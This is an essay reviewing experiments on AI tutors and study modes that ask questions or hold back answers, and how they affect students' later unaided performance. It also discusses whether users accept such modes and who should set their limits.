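Bad advice can affect people's decisions even after it stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue samples with recommendations from a biased AI, then made the same kind of errors without it. A design that gets people to reject wrong advice might prevent this, but researchers studying cognitive forcing seldom test whether it does.

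Such a check can be easy to add. About two weeks after the main experiment, the trainee teachers were invited to judge six more scenarios without AI. If Buçinca and colleagues had later given their participants more meals to judge without AI, they might have found a difference between the three forcing designs that looked equally good while the AI was there, because only the commitment step made people practise the whole task.

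## Do AI tutors that hint and question leave students better able to work alone?

Unlike most studies of AI advice, studies of AI tutors often test people without the tutor, so they can show whether questions help people learn or only slow them down. So far, tutors that hold back answers have mostly avoided the harm that a plain chatbot does. The evidence that they leave students better off than ordinary practice does is much weaker, and the clearest gain comes from one short experiment with adults.

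### Hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes from ninth to eleventh grade each had four 90-minute sessions, covering around 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam both counted towards students' grades.

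Only the practice differed between classes. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window where GPT-4 had the problem's text and an instruction to help the student solve it. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions.

In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would typically give the solution when a student asked for the answer. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask for the student's own work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. Its instructions also included the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps to reach it and the mistakes teachers expected. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student thought the slope was 2, it was to point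 out that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope directly.

The table shows the average scores. The two AI rows add the differences that Bastani and colleagues estimated, after adjusting for earlier grades and other factors, to the average of the textbook group:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
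| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base did better in practice but scored 5.4 points (17 percent) lower on the exam than the textbook group. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. The statistical uncertainty in its effect on exam scores ranges from about three points worse to two points better, so any real benefit was probably small.

The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't produce a gain. Alp Sungu, who worked on the trial, told Tech & Learning, "My thinking was GPT Tutor would be better than the control group." Students with GPT Tutor also rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated theirs, though they had done no better, and those with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

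Most students seem to have used GPT Base to get answers. In the first session, 67 percent of their opening messages pasted in the question or asked for the answer. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message by the fourth session was an attempted answer. The Turkish study is better evidence for hints than the hint-seekers' results in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Those students had chosen to ask for hints, while in Turkey the researchers decided which classes got which tutor.

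GPT Base could also have harmed students by teaching them mistakes, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51 percent of the time. Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause. Students did worse on practice problems where GPT Base tended to use a wrong method, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. Their estimates leave some room for both causes, though. They imply that an error-free GPT Base would have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points instead of 5.5, but either the 3.5-point drop or the 2-point difference could be due to chance. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces this source of harm but also gives students more reason to copy.

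### Trying before reading

GPT Tutor prompted students to attempt each problem and also withheld the solution, so the Turkish trial can't isolate the effect of the attempt. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test. About 1,200 people practised high-school mathematics. Some had to try each problem before they saw the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. The answer came either alone or with an explanation written by GPT-4. Everyone then worked on similar new problems without help.

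People learned more from explanations than from answers alone, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first. Explanations also tended to help people who read them before trying the problem. Both results fit earlier research on worked examples and productive failure.

EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a summary by a company that acknowledges its vested interest in AI, reports that participants did two practice problems, played a game for one minute and then took a two-problem test. Trying first improved test results whether people then saw a bare answer or an explanation. Among those who got explanations, accuracy was more than 10 percent higher for people who had tried first.

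This is the most direct evidence on order, because both groups saw the same material. However, no assistant asked anyone a question. A web page with an answer box and a hidden solution would have worked equally well. The experiment also doesn't show why trying first helped. The attempt may have prepared people to understand the explanation, or it may have just been practice that the others missed. A benefit after one minute also may not last until the next day.

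### Questions after a mistake

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested what asking questions adds once people have attempted a problem. They recruited 400 American adults online who could not write an equation for a fence along a river. These adults then practiced for about ten minutes, writing equations for three other fences. One enclosed a play yard with sides x and y, used 500 feet of fencing and left a ten-foot gap for a gate in one of the x sides. The full perimeter is 2x + 2y, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

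Everyone sketched the fence and typed an equation before getting any help. One group then saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a standard explanation with a diagram, and a third saw all of this plus a few sentences a language model wrote about their own mistake. The last group chatted with a Socratic tutor, which guides people with questions. The tutor ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and gave the answer only if the person hadn't found it after six replies.

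One person wrote x + 2y = 500 for the play yard. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the person answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate would change this, and the person removed a whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just a ten-foot section, and how to write the length "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening". The person then gave the right equation. They had worked out the perimeter themselves, but after the last question they had little left to do except write "− 10".

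Straight after the practice and a questionnaire, everyone took a test without help. On harder versions of the three practice problems, the groups scored as follows:

| Help after each attempt | Average practice time | Test score on practised skills |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 minutes | 41% |
| Standard explanation | 6.8 minutes | 48% |
| Standard and personal explanation | 7.3 minutes | 42% |
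| Socratic questions | 13.3 minutes | 54% |

The Socratic group scored nine points higher than the two explanation groups on average, or 0.24 standard deviations. The result only just reached statistical significance, but Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so they were unlikely to be looking for one. The Socratic group also scored 13 points higher than people who saw only the correct answer, though Asher and colleagues did not test that difference separately. Because an answer key can provide the same help, this comparison is the closest these results come to showing a gain over practice without AI.

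The questions did not help with problems beyond the practised skills. All four groups did about equally well on a new river problem and on one that combined missing sides, a gate and different costs per foot. Papert would have been more interested in problems like the combined one, since a person with a good representation of fences should be able to solve a combination they haven't been shown.

Extra practice time could also explain the gain. The Socratic group practised for about six minutes longer. The explanation groups needed just over two minutes per problem, so with six more minutes they could have done nearly three more problems. Asher and colleagues expect that questions would still work better for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they have not yet compared groups that practised for the same amount of time.

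### Schools, courses and null results

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a much longer trial of a tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers.

 

Over two school years, a trial randomly assigned whole grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to one of two kinds of remedial mathematics sessions. Some grades used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The others kept their usual remedial lessons, which included practice software without an AI tutor.

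Students given Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on the district's mathematics test. Earlier estimates suggest that the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI would have done about as much. The trial is weak evidence about what good questions can achieve, because the typical student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In a companion experiment with a single class, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after mistakes. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and could have been due to chance.

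Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, bring together six experiments in which everyone used the same AI tool but researchers steered some people towards doing more of the thinking. Steering raised later test scores in four of them:

| How researchers steered use | Effect on later test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts (Hou and colleagues) | 0.78 |
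| Written guidance (Gallegos) | 0.22 |
| Hints instead of answers (Bastani and colleagues) | 0.18 |
| Required note-taking (Kreijkes and colleagues) | 0.13 to 0.14 |

In the other two studies, the support did not improve learning outcomes. Bassner and colleagues found that a tutor with built-in support taught people no more than ChatGPT did. Franco and colleagues found that written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

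These effects compare one way of using AI with another, so a positive effect may only mean that one way did less harm than the other. The Turkish trial counts as a success here, with an effect of 0.18, even though students who used GPT Tutor did no better than students with a textbook.

In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, an ordinary chatbot raised unaided scores, which shows that people can learn from an assistant that withholds nothing. Their undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Of those who used AI, 61 percent only collaborated with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9 percent only had it do the work for them. The Turkish students behaved very differently with GPT Base. Restrictions probably matter most when people would otherwise copy.

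Other trials are harder to interpret because they used other comparisons or mixed several tools:

- *Instructor-designed AI* tools raised learning in a trial whose title reports the result, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). Socratic coaches were used in 19 classes, but 25 classes had tools that explained concepts on demand and 18 had study tutors, so the overall gain can't be credited to questions.

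- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms where human experts checked the AI's messages before students saw them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students did at least as well with these messages as with human tutors alone. The trial measured immediate success and did not follow longer-term learning.
- Eastwood and Kapoor (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, gave 132 programming students one of four assistants for three coding tasks. The Socratic assistant with the most context had the lowest share of students who could fully explain their work afterwards, and its users turned to outside chatbots most often. Both differences could be due to chance.

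### Which ingredient does the work?

A tutor that withholds answers usually also gets students to make their own attempt and responds to their mistakes, often using material a teacher has prepared. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in all these ways. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, such trials randomise the interface, not what students do in their heads, so the reason for a difference in results remains partly a guess.

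The student's own attempt has the best support, which comes from an experiment by Kumar and colleagues. But an attempt also gives people something to compare with the correct answer, so the experiment supports trying a problem and then seeing the correct answer. It doesn't show that trying would help people who never saw the answer.

Explaining a person's own mistake to them seems to add little. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, people who got such an explanation along with the standard one did no better than those who got only the standard one. This is surprising if a tutor's value lies in diagnosing mistakes. Asher and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences may have repeated the standard explanation or given people too much to read.

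The Socratic tutor also responded to particular mistakes, but it made people correct them before it confirmed the answer. They corrected 64 percent of their errors. People who corrected more of their errors did better on the test, though this may be because more able people found the corrections easier. Delaying the answer could explain the gain, but so could the smaller questions, the encouraging tone and the extra time.

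Prepared content can't explain that gain, because the Socratic tutor and both kinds of explanation used the same text and diagram. Prepared content may have mattered more in Turkey, where GPT-4 without a teacher's solution was wrong about half the time. Even there, accuracy may not have been essential, since in a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers still learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, though less than those who read correct explanations.

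Teaching advice in the prompt seems to make a modest difference at most. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 to suggest easy strategies. To find two numbers from their sum and difference, for example, it was to start with half the sum, then add half the difference to get one number and subtract it to get the other. If the sum is 20 and the difference is 6, the numbers are 10 + 3 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, said in a talk about the paper that these explanations showed signs of only a small advantage over GPT-4's usual ones.

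### Beginners and advanced students

The older research suggests that beginners need more explanation and that advanced students gain more from working things out. Trials of AI tutors have not confirmed this. Bastani and colleagues found that effects on exam results did not clearly differ between students with higher and lower earlier grades. Asher and colleagues also found no clear difference between people with higher and lower scores on the first fence problem, but they had excluded everyone who could solve it, so all their participants were beginners at the task.

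They expect questions to help most when a problem is too hard for someone to solve alone but manageable in smaller pieces. The questions would waste time on an easy problem, and someone who doesn't know what a perimeter is couldn't answer them. Their experiment didn't test this prediction, though it seems sensible.

An experiment with patent lawyers suggests a different advantage for experts. Contractor and Reyes cite Autor and colleagues (2026), who found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft. The assistant supplied text without asking questions, so the experiment can't show whether questions would have helped the junior lawyers.

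### An experiment that could separate them

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a trial that would compare a tutor that withholds answers, one that explains them and no tutor at all, with a test two weeks later. That would show whether withholding helps, provided that students in both tutor groups have to make an attempt first. To separate the other ingredients as well, researchers could use a series of groups that each add one thing:

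| Group | What happens with each practice problem | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The student reads the answer and explanation, then enters the answer | – |
| Attempt first | The student tries alone, then reads the same answer and explanation | Own attempt |
| Diagnosis | The student also reads what was wrong with their attempt | Feedback on the error |
| Second try | The student reads the diagnosis and must try again before seeing the answer | Withholding |
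| Questions | The tutor also breaks the second try into smaller questions | Questioning |

A sixth group should practise with a textbook instead of an AI assistant, because without that comparison nobody could tell whether an assistant helped students or just didn't harm them. To measure the value of prepared content, the assistant could have teachers' notes for half the students in each AI group. Every group should practise for the same length of time, with extra problems for students who finish early.

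The test should come at least two weeks later and include problems that combine what students have practised. Each group would need about 270 students at the final test, or roughly 1,600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as Asher and colleagues' 0.24 standard deviations. The four-week test in *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial of AI tools for law students preparing for the bar examination, had only 18 people per group, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than a full standard deviation.

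Finding out whether beginners and advanced students need different help would take about four times as many people, because researchers would have to compare the effect in one half of the sample with the effect in the other. They could reduce that number by testing only the groups that differ in whether the tutor withholds answers.

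## Will people accept an assistant that asks first?

Most participants in a trial use whatever assistant the researchers give them, but other users who tire of questions can switch them off or open another chatbot. A design that teaches well may therefore still do little good. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all offered modes that ask questions, and users can easily leave any of them.

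### Three learning modes and their exits

Anthropic moved first, in April 2025, with a Learning mode for universities. In this mode its assistant, Claude, asks "How would you approach this problem?" instead of giving an immediate solution, according to *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025). At first the mode worked only within Projects, saved conversations that students organise around an assignment or topic. Anthropic later opened it to everyone as a choice in a drop-down menu of styles, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*.

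OpenAI followed in July with study mode. *Introducing study mode* (2025) promises hints, quizzes and Socratic questions "instead of providing answers outright", plus questions to gauge the user's level. OpenAI built the mode by giving its ordinary models extra instructions, and expected some inconsistent behaviour as a result. Users can leave the mode in the middle of a conversation, on the web by pressing Backspace with the cursor next to the word "Study", according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also warns there that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

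Google's version, Guided Learning, came out eight days after OpenAI's. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) describes open-ended questions, step-by-step help, and a link that teachers can post for their classes. Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* notes that students can easily switch back to direct answers.

In informal tests reported in *TeachLM* (2025), all three modes spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to achieve, and OpenAI's gave away answers with little prompting. The companies have since replaced their models, so these faults may be smaller now.

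OpenAI has gone furthest towards making questions the default, though only for some users. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that direct teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, when new conversations start in that mode. Some universities and schools can require study mode, and their students then can't turn it off. But neither Study Hours nor a school's requirement covers Projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, teenagers can also disconnect a parent's linked account, though the parent gets a notification.

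### How often students get round the questions

Little is public about how many people use these modes, and the three companies' announcements include no figures on usage or how soon users leave. OpenAI mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation, but a mode can help the students who use it even if few do. Study mode was also hard to find for a time. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026) reports that the academic Ethan Mollick thought OpenAI had removed it, and that OpenAI replied that typed shortcuts still worked.

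Khan Academy has been more forthcoming about its tutor, Khanmigo. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," its founder, Sal Khan, said in an interview reprinted in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared the tutor to someone who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which some will do and most won't. In the Tennessee trial, too, students seldom messaged Khanmigo, even after making mistakes. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* describes telling Khanmigo which skills a student has mastered, so that it can offer to review earlier material. That should help students who don't know enough to ask a good question, but not those who don't want to ask one.

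In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 university students three short programming tasks and an assistant that, by default, explained concepts but wrote no code. Students could remove this restriction by pressing a "See Solution" button. Half never pressed it, 36 percent pressed it on one or two tasks, and 14 percent pressed it on all three. Students gave reasons such as needing help, lack of time, poor self-control and curiosity. Lack of time can't explain everything, since students who began on the last day were about as likely to press the button as those who began five days earlier.

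Students who pressed the button on every task averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the others. Weaker students probably needed more help, so this doesn't show that the button harmed them. The study may also overstate how often students would choose to see a solution, because they had been told they were welcome to use the button and the tasks counted for very little of the final grade. Pressing it also sent the model the text of the problem, which the restricted assistant never received, so some students may have pressed it to get better-informed help.

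Eastwood and Kapoor gave their programming students no such button, so those with a Socratic assistant could avoid its questions only by going elsewhere. Across all four versions of the assistant, 15 percent of students said they had used another chatbot, mostly because the assigned one was not helpful enough. One student called the assigned assistant "super rigid". The real figure is probably higher, because students reported their own use and the analysis left out anyone who never used the assigned assistant.

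In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a university teacher describes building a Socratic chatbot for a class of about fifteen. It worked very well for students who were willing to engage with it, but was useless for those who just wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

Students can also stay in the conversation and ignore the questions. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, had a language model rate more than 9,000 tutoring conversations for how far students followed the tutor's lead. A score of 1 means that the student always answered the tutor's questions or tried the step it suggested, and −1 means that the student always set the direction. These are the averages for the conversations with real students:

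| Tutor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human tutors, school mathematics | 0.76 |
| Khan Academy's chatbot, selected conversations | 0.68 |
| Guiding chatbot, English writing at university | 0.36 |
| Guiding chatbot, science and engineering at university | 0.30 |
| Ordinary chatbot, university programming | −0.02 |
| Ordinary chatbot, university mathematics | −0.07 |

Neagu and colleagues suggest that students can ignore a chatbot without social consequences, but may seem rude or incapable if they ignore a person's question. The gap between human tutors and chatbots fits this idea, but age could explain part of it, because the human tutors taught schoolchildren and most of the chatbots served university students. A low score is also not necessarily bad, since a student who answers a hint with a better question of her own has set the direction too.

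These studies suggest that an optional question-first mode mainly reaches people who already want to learn that way. Making it the default also reaches people who would not have looked for it, and in Kapoor and colleagues' course many of them stayed with it. Requiring it reaches the rest only where a teacher can stop students from using other chatbots, such as in a supervised classroom. Nobody seems to have compared all three arrangements using the same assistant while also tracking the use of other chatbots.

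Teachers don't always want to stop a classroom AI from giving direct answers. When teachers in a pilot wrote their own instructions for one, only 19.6 percent of the instructions forbade direct answers, according to *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026). Most of the tasks called for higher-order thinking, so there may often have been no single answer to withhold.

### What the questions cost

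Eastwood and Kapoor's message counts give an idea of the time involved. When the assistant could not see the problem or the student's code, students sent 11.1 messages per problem to a Socratic assistant and 4.7 to one that explained directly. When it could see both, the figures were 5.1 and 4.1. Much of the extra work came from telling the assistant things it could have looked up. Students still rated the Socratic assistant that could see both lowest for helping them finish the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5, while the other three versions scored between 4.1 and 4.3.

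How irritating people find an assistant's questions is a poor guide to whether the questions help them. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors tried a Socratic chatbot and one that explained things at length. One instructor complained about the questions, "I just want it to give me the solution." Only 39 percent preferred the chatbot they felt they had learned more from, and many of the others preferred the one that explained but felt they had learned more from the one that asked questions. With cognitive forcing, too, people tended to do best with the designs they liked least.

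For experts, the main drawback is repeated questions. A programmer who makes 40 requests a day and spends 20 seconds answering a question before each one loses more than 13 minutes. If the questions are about which language she uses or how much explanation she wants, the assistant could have remembered her answers from the day before. By the rule for clarifying questions, a question has no value when the assistant can already predict the reply. ChatGPT's study mode can use saved memories of a user's goals and preferred style of explanation, which should reduce this repetition. However, a stored note that someone is a beginner can be out of date within a few months.

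An assistant should answer some requests before it asks anything. If someone writes that a friend is bleeding heavily, the assistant should first tell them to press hard on the wound and call an ambulance, and only then ask where the wound is. A tutoring question would be out of place, even if the user would benefit from learning first aid later. Google's Wayfinding AI applies the same principle by showing its best answer so far alongside its questions.

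### Who wants to learn?

Psychologists distinguish two ways of asking for help. In instrumental help-seeking, people ask for just enough help to continue on their own. In executive help-seeking, they ask someone else to do the task. The same person does both, often on the same day, so an assistant can't permanently sort its users into learners and delegators.

What people say they want in general is a poor guide to what they will choose. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3 percent of 330 students wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer directly. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, half the students chose to see at least one solution. These were different students, and people can sincerely want to learn but still look at the answer when they are stuck. Only 14 percent of the 330 students wanted the tutor to ask what they didn't understand. Most wanted help when they got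 stuck partway through a problem, which suggests that an assistant should let students start before offering help.

An assistant can also look at the request itself. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a course assistant that detects homework questions and prompts students to choose the appropriate mode. More than half of its conversations took place in homework mode. OpenAI's homework reminders rely on a similar judgement. But an assistant can't tell from the text of a fraction problem alone whether it comes from a pupil avoiding homework, a pupil checking an answer she has already worked out, or a parent helping a child.

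Neagu and colleagues propose using information from outside the conversation, such as how long a student has worked on a problem, what they have tried and what they probably know already. A student who has just opened the worksheet could get a hint, and one who has been stuck for two hours could get the solution. The drawback is that the software has to monitor students' work. Even then it will sometimes be wrong about what a student needs, so it seems better to use this information to decide what to offer first than to decide what to refuse. A pupil who only wanted to check her answer can easily turn down hints, but if the assistant refuses to help her check it, she has to find another assistant.

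### Band-aids and delegation

Liu and colleagues doubt that Socratic AI and similar measures are enough. They write that these "might help at the margins", but call them "band-aids" because people will still be tempted to hand over their thinking. They compare an assistant with a mentor whose student keeps bringing coding problems. After solving several, a good mentor would notice that the student wasn't learning and talk to the student about it. Liu and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to improve what people can later do without them, as well as to satisfy people immediately.

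Unlike a study mode, which someone has to turn on, the mentor in this comparison notices a pattern that the student may have missed. But to train a model this way, developers would need to know how well users work alone weeks later, which is much harder to measure than whether they liked a reply. And if the model held back, users could get the answer from another company's model, as they could with a Socratic chatbot. The temptation that Liu and colleagues describe would therefore weaken their remedy unless most developers adopted it or users came to prefer such a model.

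Their verdict on Socratic modes is also a judgement, since they did not test one. They call it an open question whether such a mode could avoid the loss of persistence. If half of a large class does not click a "See Solution" button, a fairly large share of people may accept a Socratic mode.

A more basic objection is that adults are entitled to delegate. People hire accountants without wanting to learn accountancy, and someone who asks an assistant to convert a recipe may be happy never to do it unaided. An assistant that insists on teaching them puts its developers' idea of a good life ahead of its users'. Papert's remarks about long division support this objection, since he was content to let some skills go once machines could do the work easily.

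Liu and colleagues argue that people need to master basic skills such as fractions, even if a machine can do them, because they can't go on to algebra otherwise. This argument is strong for schoolchildren but weak for adults who don't need algebra. Another argument, which also applies to adults, is that people may not know what they are giving up. In the Turkish trial, students who practised with plain GPT-4 did worse in the exam without noticing. That is a reason to tell people about the risk and offer them practice, but it doesn't justify withholding answers from people who understand the risk and still want them.

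Delegating a skill to an AI is less of a private matter when other people depend on that skill. Patients, for example, have an interest in whether their doctor can work when the software fails. But hospitals and professional bodies can require doctors to practice regularly without it, and they are a much better guide than a general-purpose chatbot to which skills matter.

### Who sets the limit?

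Compulsory questions also conflict with Papert's own principle. If an assistant withholds a solution until the pupil has made two serious attempts, it determines what counts as a serious attempt and when she may go on, much as Suppes's teletype did. It can interpret her reasoning far better than the teletype could, but she still has to meet its conditions before she gets what she asked for.

Defaults raise a milder version of the same problem. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) points out that a tutoring system that automatically shows hints after repeated errors takes some control from the learner, even if the learner can ignore them. Learners keep more of the decision when they have to request a hint.

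In *The Children's Machine*, Papert also objected to teachers who impose one style of programming as "the right way". He quoted Turkle's comparison of Kevin, the boy with the red rocket, and Jeff, who divided his space scene into parts and wrote them on cardboard before he started. An assistant that refused to help until the child answered "What is your plan?" would suit Jeff but obstruct Kevin. Papert wanted formal methods to be "on tap, not on top", available to children who found them useful, and a tutor's questions could be offered the same way.

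The best defense of strict questioning is that learners can choose it for their own purposes. A student who wants to pass an exam might tell her assistant, "Don't show me a solution until I've tried twice, even if I ask." The assistant then withholds answers because she told it to, so in Papert's terms she has programmed the computer.

Students can learn to write such instructions. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) tested several short lessons on prompting in an introductory programming course. The longest took over half an hour and improved students' prompts by 51 percentage points at first, though the gain had shrunk to 24 points by the end of the semester. Even a brief reminder helped, mainly by getting students to specify what the AI should not provide and how it should tutor them. This shows that students can set limits when a teacher prompts them to, but not that they keep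 to those limits when a deadline is close.

A limit the student can delete with one keystroke may fail just when she needs it. She could choose a stronger one, such as a ten-minute wait before the assistant drops the rule. The assistant would then sometimes refuse what she wants at that moment, but under a rule she wrote and can still change. Study Hours could work this way for a teenager who picks the times herself. If her parents pick them, the software behaves the same way but serves their purpose rather than hers. Younger children will usually need an adult to choose for them, and Papert's objection is then strongest if the child can't skip a question that isn't helping.
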